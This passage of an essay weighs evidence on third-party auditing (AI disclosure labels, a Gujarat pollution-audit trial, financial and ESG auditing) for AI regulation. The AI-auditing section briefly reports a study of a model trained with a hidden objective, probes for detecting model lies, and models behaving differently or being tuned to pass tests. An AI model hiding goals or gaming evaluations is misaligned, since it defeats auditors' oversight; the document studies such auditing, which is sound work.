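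People who are too trusting when information is withheld might still use it well once they have it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether ten skin images showed cancer, whether to approve ten loans and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. For each of these 30 decisions, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Every correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents. The experimenters replaced the systems after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

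Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. At each of these levels, 50 people saw only the systems' names and another 50 also saw an accuracy label. Another 30 people, who all faced nine bad systems, saw both each system's accuracy and the quality of its training data, which together identified the good system with certainty.

The accuracy label resembled a certificate from a mediocre certifier. Every good system had a high label, so a low label always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high labels too. The experimenters told participants how often bad systems got high labels, which most buyers won't know about a real certifier. The value of such a label depends on how many bad products are on sale, as the table shows. Its middle columns follow from the experiment's settings, and its last column gives the measured effect of the labels on earnings.

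| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a system with a high label is right | Extra coins per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

Earlier studies suggested that people working alone get about 55% of these decisions right. So with six bad systems, the label should make AI a good choice instead of a poor one. With nine bad systems, three quarters of the systems with a high label are bad, so a sensible participant should ignore them all.

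The labels had no detectable effect on how often people used AI, but they helped people pick better systems. This raised earnings by the equivalent of 1.2 correct answers in ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 when six were. People without labels earned about 39 fewer coins per ten decisions when six systems were bad than when three were, and the labels made up nearly two thirds of that loss. When nine were bad, people with labels still left far too many decisions to AI.

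Full disclosure helped much more. With nine bad systems, it raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions, equivalent to about three more correct answers. But fully informed participants delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Their reluctance cost them an average of 147 of the roughly 810 coins they would have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons, but the experiment can't separate them.

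People without labels learned surprisingly little in 30 rounds, even though they were shown after each decision whether it was correct. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Feedback may be a weak substitute for disclosure when products keep changing, as AI models do.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that regulators should enforce simple minimum disclosures, even incomplete ones. Their experiment supports part of this by showing that ordinary people can use a crude label. But it had no real sellers, prices were fixed, and the labels were honest and free, so it doesn't show whether companies would supply such labels without a law. The bad systems were also extreme. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions does much worse than a coin toss, while a typical bad product is probably harder to recognise and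 less harmful to choose. Accuracy is also easier to put on a label than fairness or safety, as Erlei and colleagues acknowledge. Participants' mistakes hurt only themselves, so the experiment can't show how buyers would use labels about harm to other people.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The labels were accurate because the experimenters wrote them. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's work might write one that favors the company. The best evidence on this problem comes from a field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

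Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report. But while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, plants that reported a price had paid 24,000 on average, and plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

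The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

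The researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system and found that its audits were badly inaccurate. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an important air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Invented readings just under the limit cost nothing to produce and are unlikely to attract attention.

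Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Some auditors still misreported, putting 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at the same time. Under the new system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. The improvement therefore can't be explained just by better firms joining the new system. When Duflo and colleagues compare each firm's readings with the back-checks, the estimate is in the same direction but is not statistically significant at conventional levels.

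About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. This pattern fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

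The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated drop from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also bad. That seems reasonable, but someone planning a similar reform should probably expect an effect nearer the lower figure.

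The plants cleaned up because a regulator would see the results. The auditors sent their reports only to the plant and the regulator, so the trial is good evidence that independent verification works when the reports are confidential. It didn't test whether publishing them would have had any further effect.

### Which reform did the work

The trial measures the combined effect of four reforms introduced together. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and Duflo and colleagues don't claim to know how much each contributed. In economic theory, having a regulator pick the auditor might be enough, even if the company still pays. Gujarat's plants lost control of both the choice of auditor and the payment, so the trial doesn't show whether that cheaper arrangement would work.

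There is some evidence about the separate effects of the new system's parts. Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year, when reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old. The bonus probably made auditors more truthful, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also worked on their own. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

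Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other. A flat fee does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee won't cover the measurements. Better-paid auditors can still take bribes if nobody back-checks their work, and even with back-checks, they have a reason to build a reputation for leniency unless they are randomly assigned. This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it is a good reason not to adopt only the cheapest reform. The flat fee was nearly double what plants had been paying, mostly because honest audits involve work that many auditors had been skipping.

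*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report to one of the trial's funders, gives preliminary results from a second experiment, in which retired staff of the regulator carried out extra inspections. These raised the number of inspections per plant from about two to four a year. Inspected plants received more citations for violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that several steps still lay between an inspection and a penalty. The extra inspections made detection more likely without making punishment much more likely, so breaking the rules was still profitable.

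Better auditors also couldn't report on plants that never submitted an audit. About 30% of the plants filed nothing in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. This share did not differ significantly between the two systems. Some of these plants had changed products or closed, and others disputed that the rule applied to them.

In response to the trial, the regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is the research centre to which the four economists belong.

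### How access affects what an auditor can find

An honest auditor can still miss a fault if the company shows her too little. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then had teams search for it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

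Training data can contain direct evidence of what a developer taught a model, while a team restricted to queries has to guess which questions would expose it. The result therefore makes sense, but only one team worked under the restriction, so its failure could partly reflect its skill, luck or the particular objective. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two a company should have to provide.

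Goyal and colleagues study the question more systematically by varying how far inside a model an auditor can see, how many queries she can make and how much computation she can use to analyse the results. For each combination, they train a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job and score it on cases it hasn't seen. They can then see which combinations do equally well. If many queries with little access work as well as few queries with deep access, a company could offer the first instead of the second.

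One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Queries and computation mattered more than access, which isn't surprising because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

The invented hiring program, which shortlisted 30% of 200 men and 21% of 200 women, shows why extra data is valuable here. If those applicants are a random sample, the standard error of the 9-point gap is √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.21 × 0.79/200), or about 4.3 points. The 95% range runs from roughly 0.5 to 17.5 points, so the true gap could be trivial or large. Four times as many applicants would halve the width of that range.

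Access to the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output, was decisive in a second task, where the developer might cheat. The task used 1,500 small models, and the probe had to judge whether the developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. The hiring vendor could cheat this way by returning a man's score whenever the auditor submitted a woman's application. Collecting more scores wouldn't help the auditor, because more falsified scores would only make it more confident of the wrong answer.

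In the third task, the probe had to detect lies in replies from four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, while deeper access added much less. More data and computation helped modestly. When the probe hadn't been trained on the kind of lie being tested, deeper access sometimes didn't help, but more computation still did.

These results weaken the claim that auditors always need complete access. A developer worried about trade secrets could reasonably offer more queries instead of deeper access for a bias audit. It has a much weaker case for refusing deeper access when the audit is meant to rule out deception by the developer, which is also the purpose of the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

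The exact trade-offs shouldn't guide regulation yet. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and those in the fairness task took only five inputs. The probes also learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor often won't have. Goyal and colleagues note that their scores are minimums, because a better method might find more with the same resources. They also didn't vary access to documents and logs, which might be the quickest way to discover that a company ignored its own test results.

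*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* reports early testing of a broader procedure that does examine the organisation. The reviewer interviews the people who commissioned, built and use a system, and the people it affects, then scores the system against a table of good practices for each stage of its life and recommends improvements. The researchers tried the procedure on a large company's tool for tagging business documents and a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and also interviewed six experienced practitioners. They report that it was usable in both organisations and found problems specific to each system, though it needed flexibility and good timing.

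This is evidence that the procedure is feasible, but much weaker evidence that it is effective. The people who designed it also ran both trials, and nobody compared its findings with what an ordinary internal review would have caught. The team also assumes that good development practices lead to better systems, and says that testing this assumption would take long studies across several fields.

### From textile plants to AI companies

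Laboratory subjects are probably a fair guide to how people choose a consumer chatbot. A bank spending millions of dollars on software should be harder to fool, because it can hire specialists to ask why a test result is missing. The experiments are least useful for studying harm to people outside the transaction.

The basic problem in Gujarat should also arise in AI, and could be even worse, because a testing company might depend on two or three large developers for most of its income.

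The remedy will be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, standard instruments and 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year. AI has only a handful of specialised testing companies, so a random draw could assign a developer an auditor who can't do the work. A regulator could draw from a short list of qualified firms, but only once those firms exist.

Gujarat's regulator also had real power over the plants, which were small or medium-sized businesses. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them. An AI regulator without comparable powers might get more truthful audits from the same reforms but see little change in how developers behave.

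Back-checks, however, could work better for AI than for pollution. Emissions change from day to day, and the typical back-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team could rerun the same test on the same version. But rerunning a test wouldn't correct flaws in the test itself. Gujarat's plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run cleaner on those days, and AI models may also behave differently during a test.

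When experimenters plant faults in a model, they can score the auditors because they know what is there, but a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident. In a field audit of a commercial model, the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If she finds nothing, the model may be sound or she may have missed something.

That makes planted faults more useful for testing auditors than for predicting how many real faults they will catch. A regulator could occasionally give an auditor a model with a known fault and base her accreditation or pay on whether she finds it. This would be a kind of back-check for questions where nobody can take a second reading. The test would work only if she couldn't tell the altered model from an ordinary assignment.

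## What financial auditing shows about voluntary and compulsory verification

Outside auditors have checked company accounts for more than a century, and Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing as a model for AI. Governments have required audits of some companies and not others, and have several times changed which companies the requirement covers. Economists can therefore compare companies that had to be audited with companies that did not, which nobody can yet do for AI.

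### How a financial audit works

Suppose a furniture maker reports a yearly profit of $10 million. Its managers write the financial statements using accounting standards, which determine, for example, which year to count a sale in if the customer receives the tables in December and pays in February. The auditor, an outside accounting firm, checks whether the statements follow the standards.

Auditors look for material errors, meaning those that could change a reasonable investor's decision. They commonly start with a threshold of 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $500,000 if the furniture maker earned $10 million before tax. The auditor can ignore a misfiled taxi receipt, but an error below the threshold may still be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a bribe.

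Auditors usually check the largest transactions one by one and sample the rest. If 2% of the invoices are false, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^100). If only 3 invoices in 10,000 are false, the chance is about 3%. Sampling therefore usually finds common errors but misses rare ones. Auditors also gather evidence from sources outside managers' control, for example by asking the company's bank to confirm its balance.

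The audit ends with a short written opinion. In an unqualified, or "clean", opinion, the auditor states with reasonable assurance that the accounts are fair in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor names an exception, and in an adverse one, the auditor rejects the accounts as a whole. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion.

At a listed US company, the audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, hires the auditor and sets the fee. Investors who lose money can sue the auditor. If the auditor's opinion accompanied a public share offering, the auditor is liable for material errors in the accounts it certified unless it can show it investigated reasonably. A public regulator also inspects a selection of each audit firm's work. The company still pays for the audit, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial there,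 so these safeguards have to offset the auditor's incentive to please its client.

### From voluntary audits to Sarbanes-Oxley

Many American companies hired auditors before any federal law required them to. The economist George Benston reported that certified accountants audited 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and 94% in 1934. In a 1982 study of audits from the 1920s, Chee Chow found that companies with heavier debts were more likely to be audited, presumably because their lenders wanted it.

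After the crash of 1929, Congress made disclosure compulsory. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new shares to the public to publish the important facts, including audited accounts, and left investors to judge the offer. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required regular reports from companies whose shares were already trading on an exchange.

These laws didn't prevent the Enron scandal. Enron, an energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits through partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, some of them run by its own finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, gave the accounts clean opinions. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002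 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had already lost its clients and stopped auditing.

Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year, so it had far more to lose than Enron's fees. But the partners who ran the Enron account depended on that one client. The need to protect its reputation encourages a firm to audit honestly only if the firm can control the people who sign its audit opinions.

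Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and put each company's audit committee in charge of hiring its auditor. It required managers to report on their internal controls (procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment), and Section 404 required an auditor to check those controls. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad work.

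### What share prices show about compulsory disclosure

George Benston doubted that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 had helped investors. In a 1973 study, he compared large companies that had already published their sales figures with companies that began only when the Act required it. If investors had badly needed the information, the two groups' share prices should have behaved differently, but he found no measurable effect.

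The study is weaker evidence against mandates in general than it first appears. Most companies on the exchange already had audits, so the law could add less. In addition, share prices respond only to surprises, and investors may have predicted much of what the newly published figures showed.

Earlier studies had mostly found that share returns didn't change but became less volatile. *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) instead examines whether earnings reports became more informative to investors after the 1934 Act. It concludes that they did, and credits both compulsory disclosure and stricter enforcement of accounting standards.

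The best test of a disclosure mandate came in 1964, when Congress extended disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared these companies with similar ones on the exchanges, which had been subject to the rules for decades. Shares in the companies most affected by the law returned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. From when the law was first proposed until it took effect, these shares outperformed those of the comparison companies by an estimated 11.5% to 22.1%.

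These are large gains, and they suggest that the companies had been disclosing less than their shareholders wanted. Greenstone and colleagues think the law made managers focus more on shareholders' interests, though they can't tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders. The longer estimate is less certain, because other news could have affected the two groups' share prices differently over so many months.

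The 1964 law imposed several duties, including audited annual accounts, fuller information before shareholder votes and reports of insiders' trades. The study supports these duties combined and doesn't show how much the audits contributed. The laws of 1934 and 1964 also required both verification and publication, so neither is a good guide to a rule under which AI audits would go only to a regulator.

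### What lenders pay for a voluntary audit

Private companies in the United States generally don't have to be audited, so researchers can compare those that are with those that aren't. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2010) analysed 26,005 yearly records from such companies. The median company had $2.6 million in assets. About a quarter of the records came with an audit. For the rest, an accountant had either arranged the company's figures into statements without giving any assurance or carried out a "review", in which the accountant reports only that nothing seemed wrong.

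Audited companies paid interest rates that were 0.64 percentage points lower on average. On $2 million of debt, that would save $12,800 a year. Most companies still went without an audit, which suggests that many expected an audit to cost more than it would save.

Well-run companies may be more likely to buy audits and would get cheaper loans anyway, so comparing audited and unaudited companies could mislead. Few companies changed their level of verification during the study, so Minnis could not compare the same company with and without an audit. He relied instead on differences between states, whose tax and licensing rules make audits more common in some places than others for reasons unrelated to how well a company is run. He got similar results when he matched audited companies with comparable unaudited ones. The method is reasonable, but it fails if the state rules affect what banks charge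 in some other way.

Lenders also based their interest rates more closely on a company's reported finances when an auditor had checked them. Audited profits predicted the next year's cash flow better, mainly because of accruals, which are entries for money a company has earned or owes but that hasn't yet changed hands. Accruals require estimates, so managers can easily get them wrong or manipulate them. The benefit was concentrated in smaller companies, which tend to have less accounting expertise. Minnis's published 2011 version reports the same pattern.

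Other estimates of the discount vary. Minnis cites a study of loan files from two American banks that found a discount of 0.25 points and a South Korean study that found 0.60, while a US survey found no link. Cassar points out in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* that lenders to private companies have other sources of information, which may limit what an audit adds. Loy and Mohrmann (2022) pooled the research on what private companies pay to borrow and found that verification was one of the three main groups of factors, along with borrower and lender traits. The discount is probably real, but its size depends on what else the lender knows.

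Voluntary demand for audits can also weaken when audits are most needed. *Economic Growth and Financial Statement Verification* (Lisowsky, Minnis and Sutherland, 2019) examines the financial statements that banks collected from borrowers between 2002 and 2011. In the housing boom before 2008, banks cut back on collecting clean audited statements from construction companies nearly twice as fast as from companies in other industries. One plausible reason is that banks competing for fast-growing customers don't want to burden them with paperwork. Customers of AI companies may feel the same competitive pressure, since a hospital that insists on an audit could get a new system months later than a neighbouring hospital.

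### How a mandate can erase a signal

A less obvious drawback of compulsory audits is that they stop good companies from standing out by choosing to be audited. Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, tested this in the United Kingdom. In 2004 the government raised the turnover limit for skipping an audit from £1 million to £5.6 million, which made audits voluntary for thousands of private companies that had been required to have them.

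In *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for Singapore's accountancy institute (ISCA), Lennox reports that 3,440 of 5,139 companies kept their audit in the first year it was voluntary and the other 1,699 dropped it. The companies that kept it had also been audited the year before, so lenders had no more assurance about their accounts. But their credit ratings improved, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance, probably because keeping a voluntary audit showed lenders that the company was willing to be checked.

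Ratings fell at the companies that dropped the audit. This result is harder to interpret because those companies lost the assurance of an audit and also revealed that they didn't want one.

An invented example shows what the signal from a voluntary audit is worth. Suppose 60 of 100 companies are careful and have a 2% chance of defaulting on a loan, and the other 40 have a 7% chance. If all 100 must buy an audit and look alike to lenders, lenders charge every company for the average risk of 4%. If audits are voluntary and only the careful companies keep them, lenders charge those companies for a 2% risk and the others for a 7% risk. The careful companies gain what the others lose, and the number of defaults stays the same. Society benefits only if credit moves to better projects or if the abandoned audits weren't worth their fees. A mandate might also have prevented some defaults by forcing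 careless companies to keep better books, but the study doesn't measure this.

Some companies had evidently been buying the cheapest audit they could. In the last year that audits were compulsory, companies that later dropped the audit paid an average of £4,270 for it, while those that kept it paid £5,680. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the company and the audit firm. Requiring a reluctant company to buy an audit doesn't by itself make it want a thorough one.

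Lennox accepts that auditing is partly a public good, and that companies may buy too little of it because investors and lenders benefit without paying. He argues that this matters little when few outsiders benefit. An audit of a small family business probably does benefit few outsiders, but an audit of an AI model that could help someone make a weapon would probably benefit many.

An AI law could require a modest level of assurance and leave higher levels optional. This would keep some of the signal from voluntary verification, because a developer could still distinguish itself by going further than the law required. Brundage and colleagues would start all developers of the most capable models at level 1 of their assurance scale and soon move the leading few to level 2.

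### The cost of auditing internal controls

Section 404 required auditors to check a company's procedures as well as its accounts. It applied first to companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands, so the economist Peter Iliev could compare companies just above and just below the threshold. In a 2010 study, he found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees. It also led companies to report profits more cautiously, which suggests less manipulation, but its net effect was to lower the market value of small companies. Shareholders apparently thought the rule's costs to these companies outweighed its benefits.

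In 2017 Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay reached a more favourable conclusion by studying small companies that were never required to have their controls audited. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies about $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some companies left weak controls unrepaired, which cost them an estimated $719 million in earnings. Others failed to report weaknesses, which delayed an estimated $935 million fall in their market value. The last two estimates are less certain than the fee savings because they depend on guessing which companies had hidden problems.

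The two studies cover different periods. Iliev studied the first years of the rule, when auditors were still working out what it required. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its original standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls. The cost of a mandate thus depends heavily on the standard auditors must follow. An early version can be unnecessarily expensive, so AI regulators should expect to revise their first standards.

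### Who checks the auditors

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects other firms at least once every three years. It examines parts of selected audits and publishes a report on each firm. Its most widely used measure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates, which cover 780 audits by 143 firms.

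| Audit firms | Deficiency rate, 2024 | Deficiency rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms (the "Big Four") | 20% | 8% |
| US firms in global networks (the Big Four and two others) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
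| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) put the overall rate for 2023 at 46%, so it has halved in two years. Audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB reports separately, did much worse. Inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

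An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. Of 312 audits inspected in 2025, only one led a company to correct its published accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The Center represents the audit industry, and some errors may remain undiscovered, but the distinction between a deficient audit and incorrect accounts is sound. Deficiency rates also exaggerate how common poor audits are, because inspectors pick most audits for their risk and only some at random, as Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* explains.

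It is unclear why the rates fell so fast. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that a fall as large as the Big Four's had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being random. If the recent trend had continued, their rate would have been 14% to 17%, but it was 8%. Ernst & Young's rate went from 37% to 28% to 5% in successive years.

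The audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* shows that the PCAOB completed 28 cases against auditors in 2025 before its chair left in July and only five afterwards. Inspections abroad, where that pressure doesn't apply, found slightly more problems in 2025, according to a survey of audit regulators described in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

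None of this proves leniency, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog article describes its explanation as speculative. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, but the law keeps those challenges secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the board removed any findings. The PCAOB's chair wants inspectors to make more use of firms' own assessments when choosing audits to examine, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That could direct inspectors to risky clients sooner, but it would also give firms some influence over what inspectors look at.

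Some evidence suggests that credible oversight of auditors helps the companies they audit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015) describes research that used PCAOB inspections of foreign audit firms to study how more believable accounts affect a company's ability to raise money and invest. But that benefit depends on investors trusting the inspector. An inspector of AI auditors would need to publish how it selects audits to inspect and how many draft findings it withdraws. Otherwise, a falling deficiency rate would be just as hard to interpret.

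### How well the comparison with AI holds

Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as a sale or a debt. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for outside assessments of AI nascent. Developers usually negotiate each assessment privately and can influence its timing, its scope and whether anyone publishes the result. Under those conditions, two competent auditors could both follow their instructions and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

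Settled standards can also help a company mislead people. Accounting practice in Enron's time let companies keep certain partnerships off their books if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the capital, and Enron designed partnerships around that figure. An AI developer could likewise train a model to score just above a required mark on a known test. The history of accounting supports writing standards for AI, but it also suggests that auditors need the authority to look beyond a rule's exact wording.

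A financial auditor has something stable to examine, because a company's financial year ends on a fixed date and its sales leave records with customers and banks. An AI system can change after the audit when its developer updates it or people start using it differently. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it remains valid. In its 2023 request for comment, NTIA quoted a similar warning from the government's standards institute about systems trained on data that changes over time.

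Auditing a developer's internal controls avoids some of this difficulty, because procedures usually change more slowly than models. An auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests its own policy required before each release, and whether anyone overruled a failed result. The auditor could also ask a cloud provider to confirm how much computing power the developer had used, much as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a company's balances. Section 404 is therefore a closer precedent for AI than the traditional audit of accounts, though its early costs were high.

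The natural experiments are least informative about harm to outsiders. They measure share prices, interest rates and credit ratings, which reflect gains and losses to investors and lenders. These measures wouldn't capture the loss to a job applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects. A mandate could therefore prevent a great deal of such harm without the experiments finding any benefit, but they also provide no evidence that auditing prevents it.

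Financial auditing is an established profession with licensing exams and thousands of firms, and its auditors still fall short fairly often. Outside the global networks, inspectors found too little evidence behind 32% of the audits they examined at US firms on the three-year cycle and 58% of those at foreign firms. AI auditing firms are newer and their methods less settled, so they will probably make unsupported judgements at least as often at first. Brundage and colleagues want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee them. The record of financial auditing suggests such a body should start inspecting as soon as audits become compulsory.

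Auditors' liability would be harder to copy for AI. When false accounts come to light, the share price falls and investors can estimate their losses. Someone hurt by an AI system would have to show that a competent audit would have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. The damages could also far exceed what a small testing company could pay. Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four, and regulators have since had good reason to avoid destroying another, because large companies would have too few auditors to choose from. AI auditing would start with the same problem if only two or three firms could examine the most advanced models.

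Financial auditors also promise much less than an audit of AI safety would. A clean opinion means that the accounts describe the company fairly, not that the business is sound or the shares are worth buying. A badly run company can get one by reporting its losses honestly. The public believes that auditors guarantee more than this, and accountants call the difference the "expectation gap".

The AI equivalent of a financial audit is a check of a specific claim, such as a developer's reported refusal rate on a named test. Judging whether a model is safe to release requires predicting how people will use it and what it will do in new situations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to evaluate safety practices as well as verify claims, but the evidence from financial auditing mostly supports verification.

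US auditors do make one prediction about a company's future. They must warn readers if there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for another year. Andersen's last opinion on Enron's annual accounts, in February 2001, contained no such warning, and Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

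## What sustainability reports, workplace audits and product certificates show

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports cover some of the harm to outsiders that studies of financial auditing can miss. Companies use them to describe matters such as their carbon emissions, treatment of workers and board conduct. Many companies pay an outside firm to check the report.

An ESG report is harder to check than a set of accounts, for reasons that also apply to AI. Profit is a single figure in dollars, but no accepted formula weighs a mining company's emissions cuts against a rise in injuries among its miners. Nobody has settled how to measure good treatment of workers or a model's resistance to misuse. The readers also include employees, neighbours and campaigners, who may own no shares and may want to know different things.

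### Six ratings of the same companies

Investors who don't want to read ESG reports can buy ratings that condense them into a score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six prominent agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two agencies' scores move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Credit ratings, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default, have a correlation of 0.99 between agencies.

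Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out why the agencies disagreed. Differences in what the agencies covered, such as whether they considered lobbying, accounted for 38% of the disagreement, and differences in how much weight they gave each category for 6%. The other 56% came from measuring the same thing in different ways. For example, one agency might judge a company's labour practices by how many workers quit, and another by how many took it to court.

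Some disagreement is legitimate, because investors have different values and may want different ratings. But values mostly explain why agencies cover different topics and weight them differently. When two agencies both claim to measure labour practices and reach opposite conclusions, at least one is probably giving its customers a poor measure. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers grouped the indicators, though they got consistent results using a standards body's grouping.

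Changing who pays wouldn't fix this. Investors pay for ESG ratings, so the companies being rated can't shop around for a lenient agency, yet the ratings still conflict. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in the others. An AI auditor who admires a developer's security team might also judge its bias testing too generously, which is a reason to have different people assess different risks.

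Berg and colleagues warn that conflicting ratings weaken a company's reason to improve, because it can't tell which changes investors will reward. Two AI certifiers that each award an overall safety score could easily create the same confusion. Publishing the result of each named test would be more useful, because readers could see whether the certifiers had measured the same thing.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

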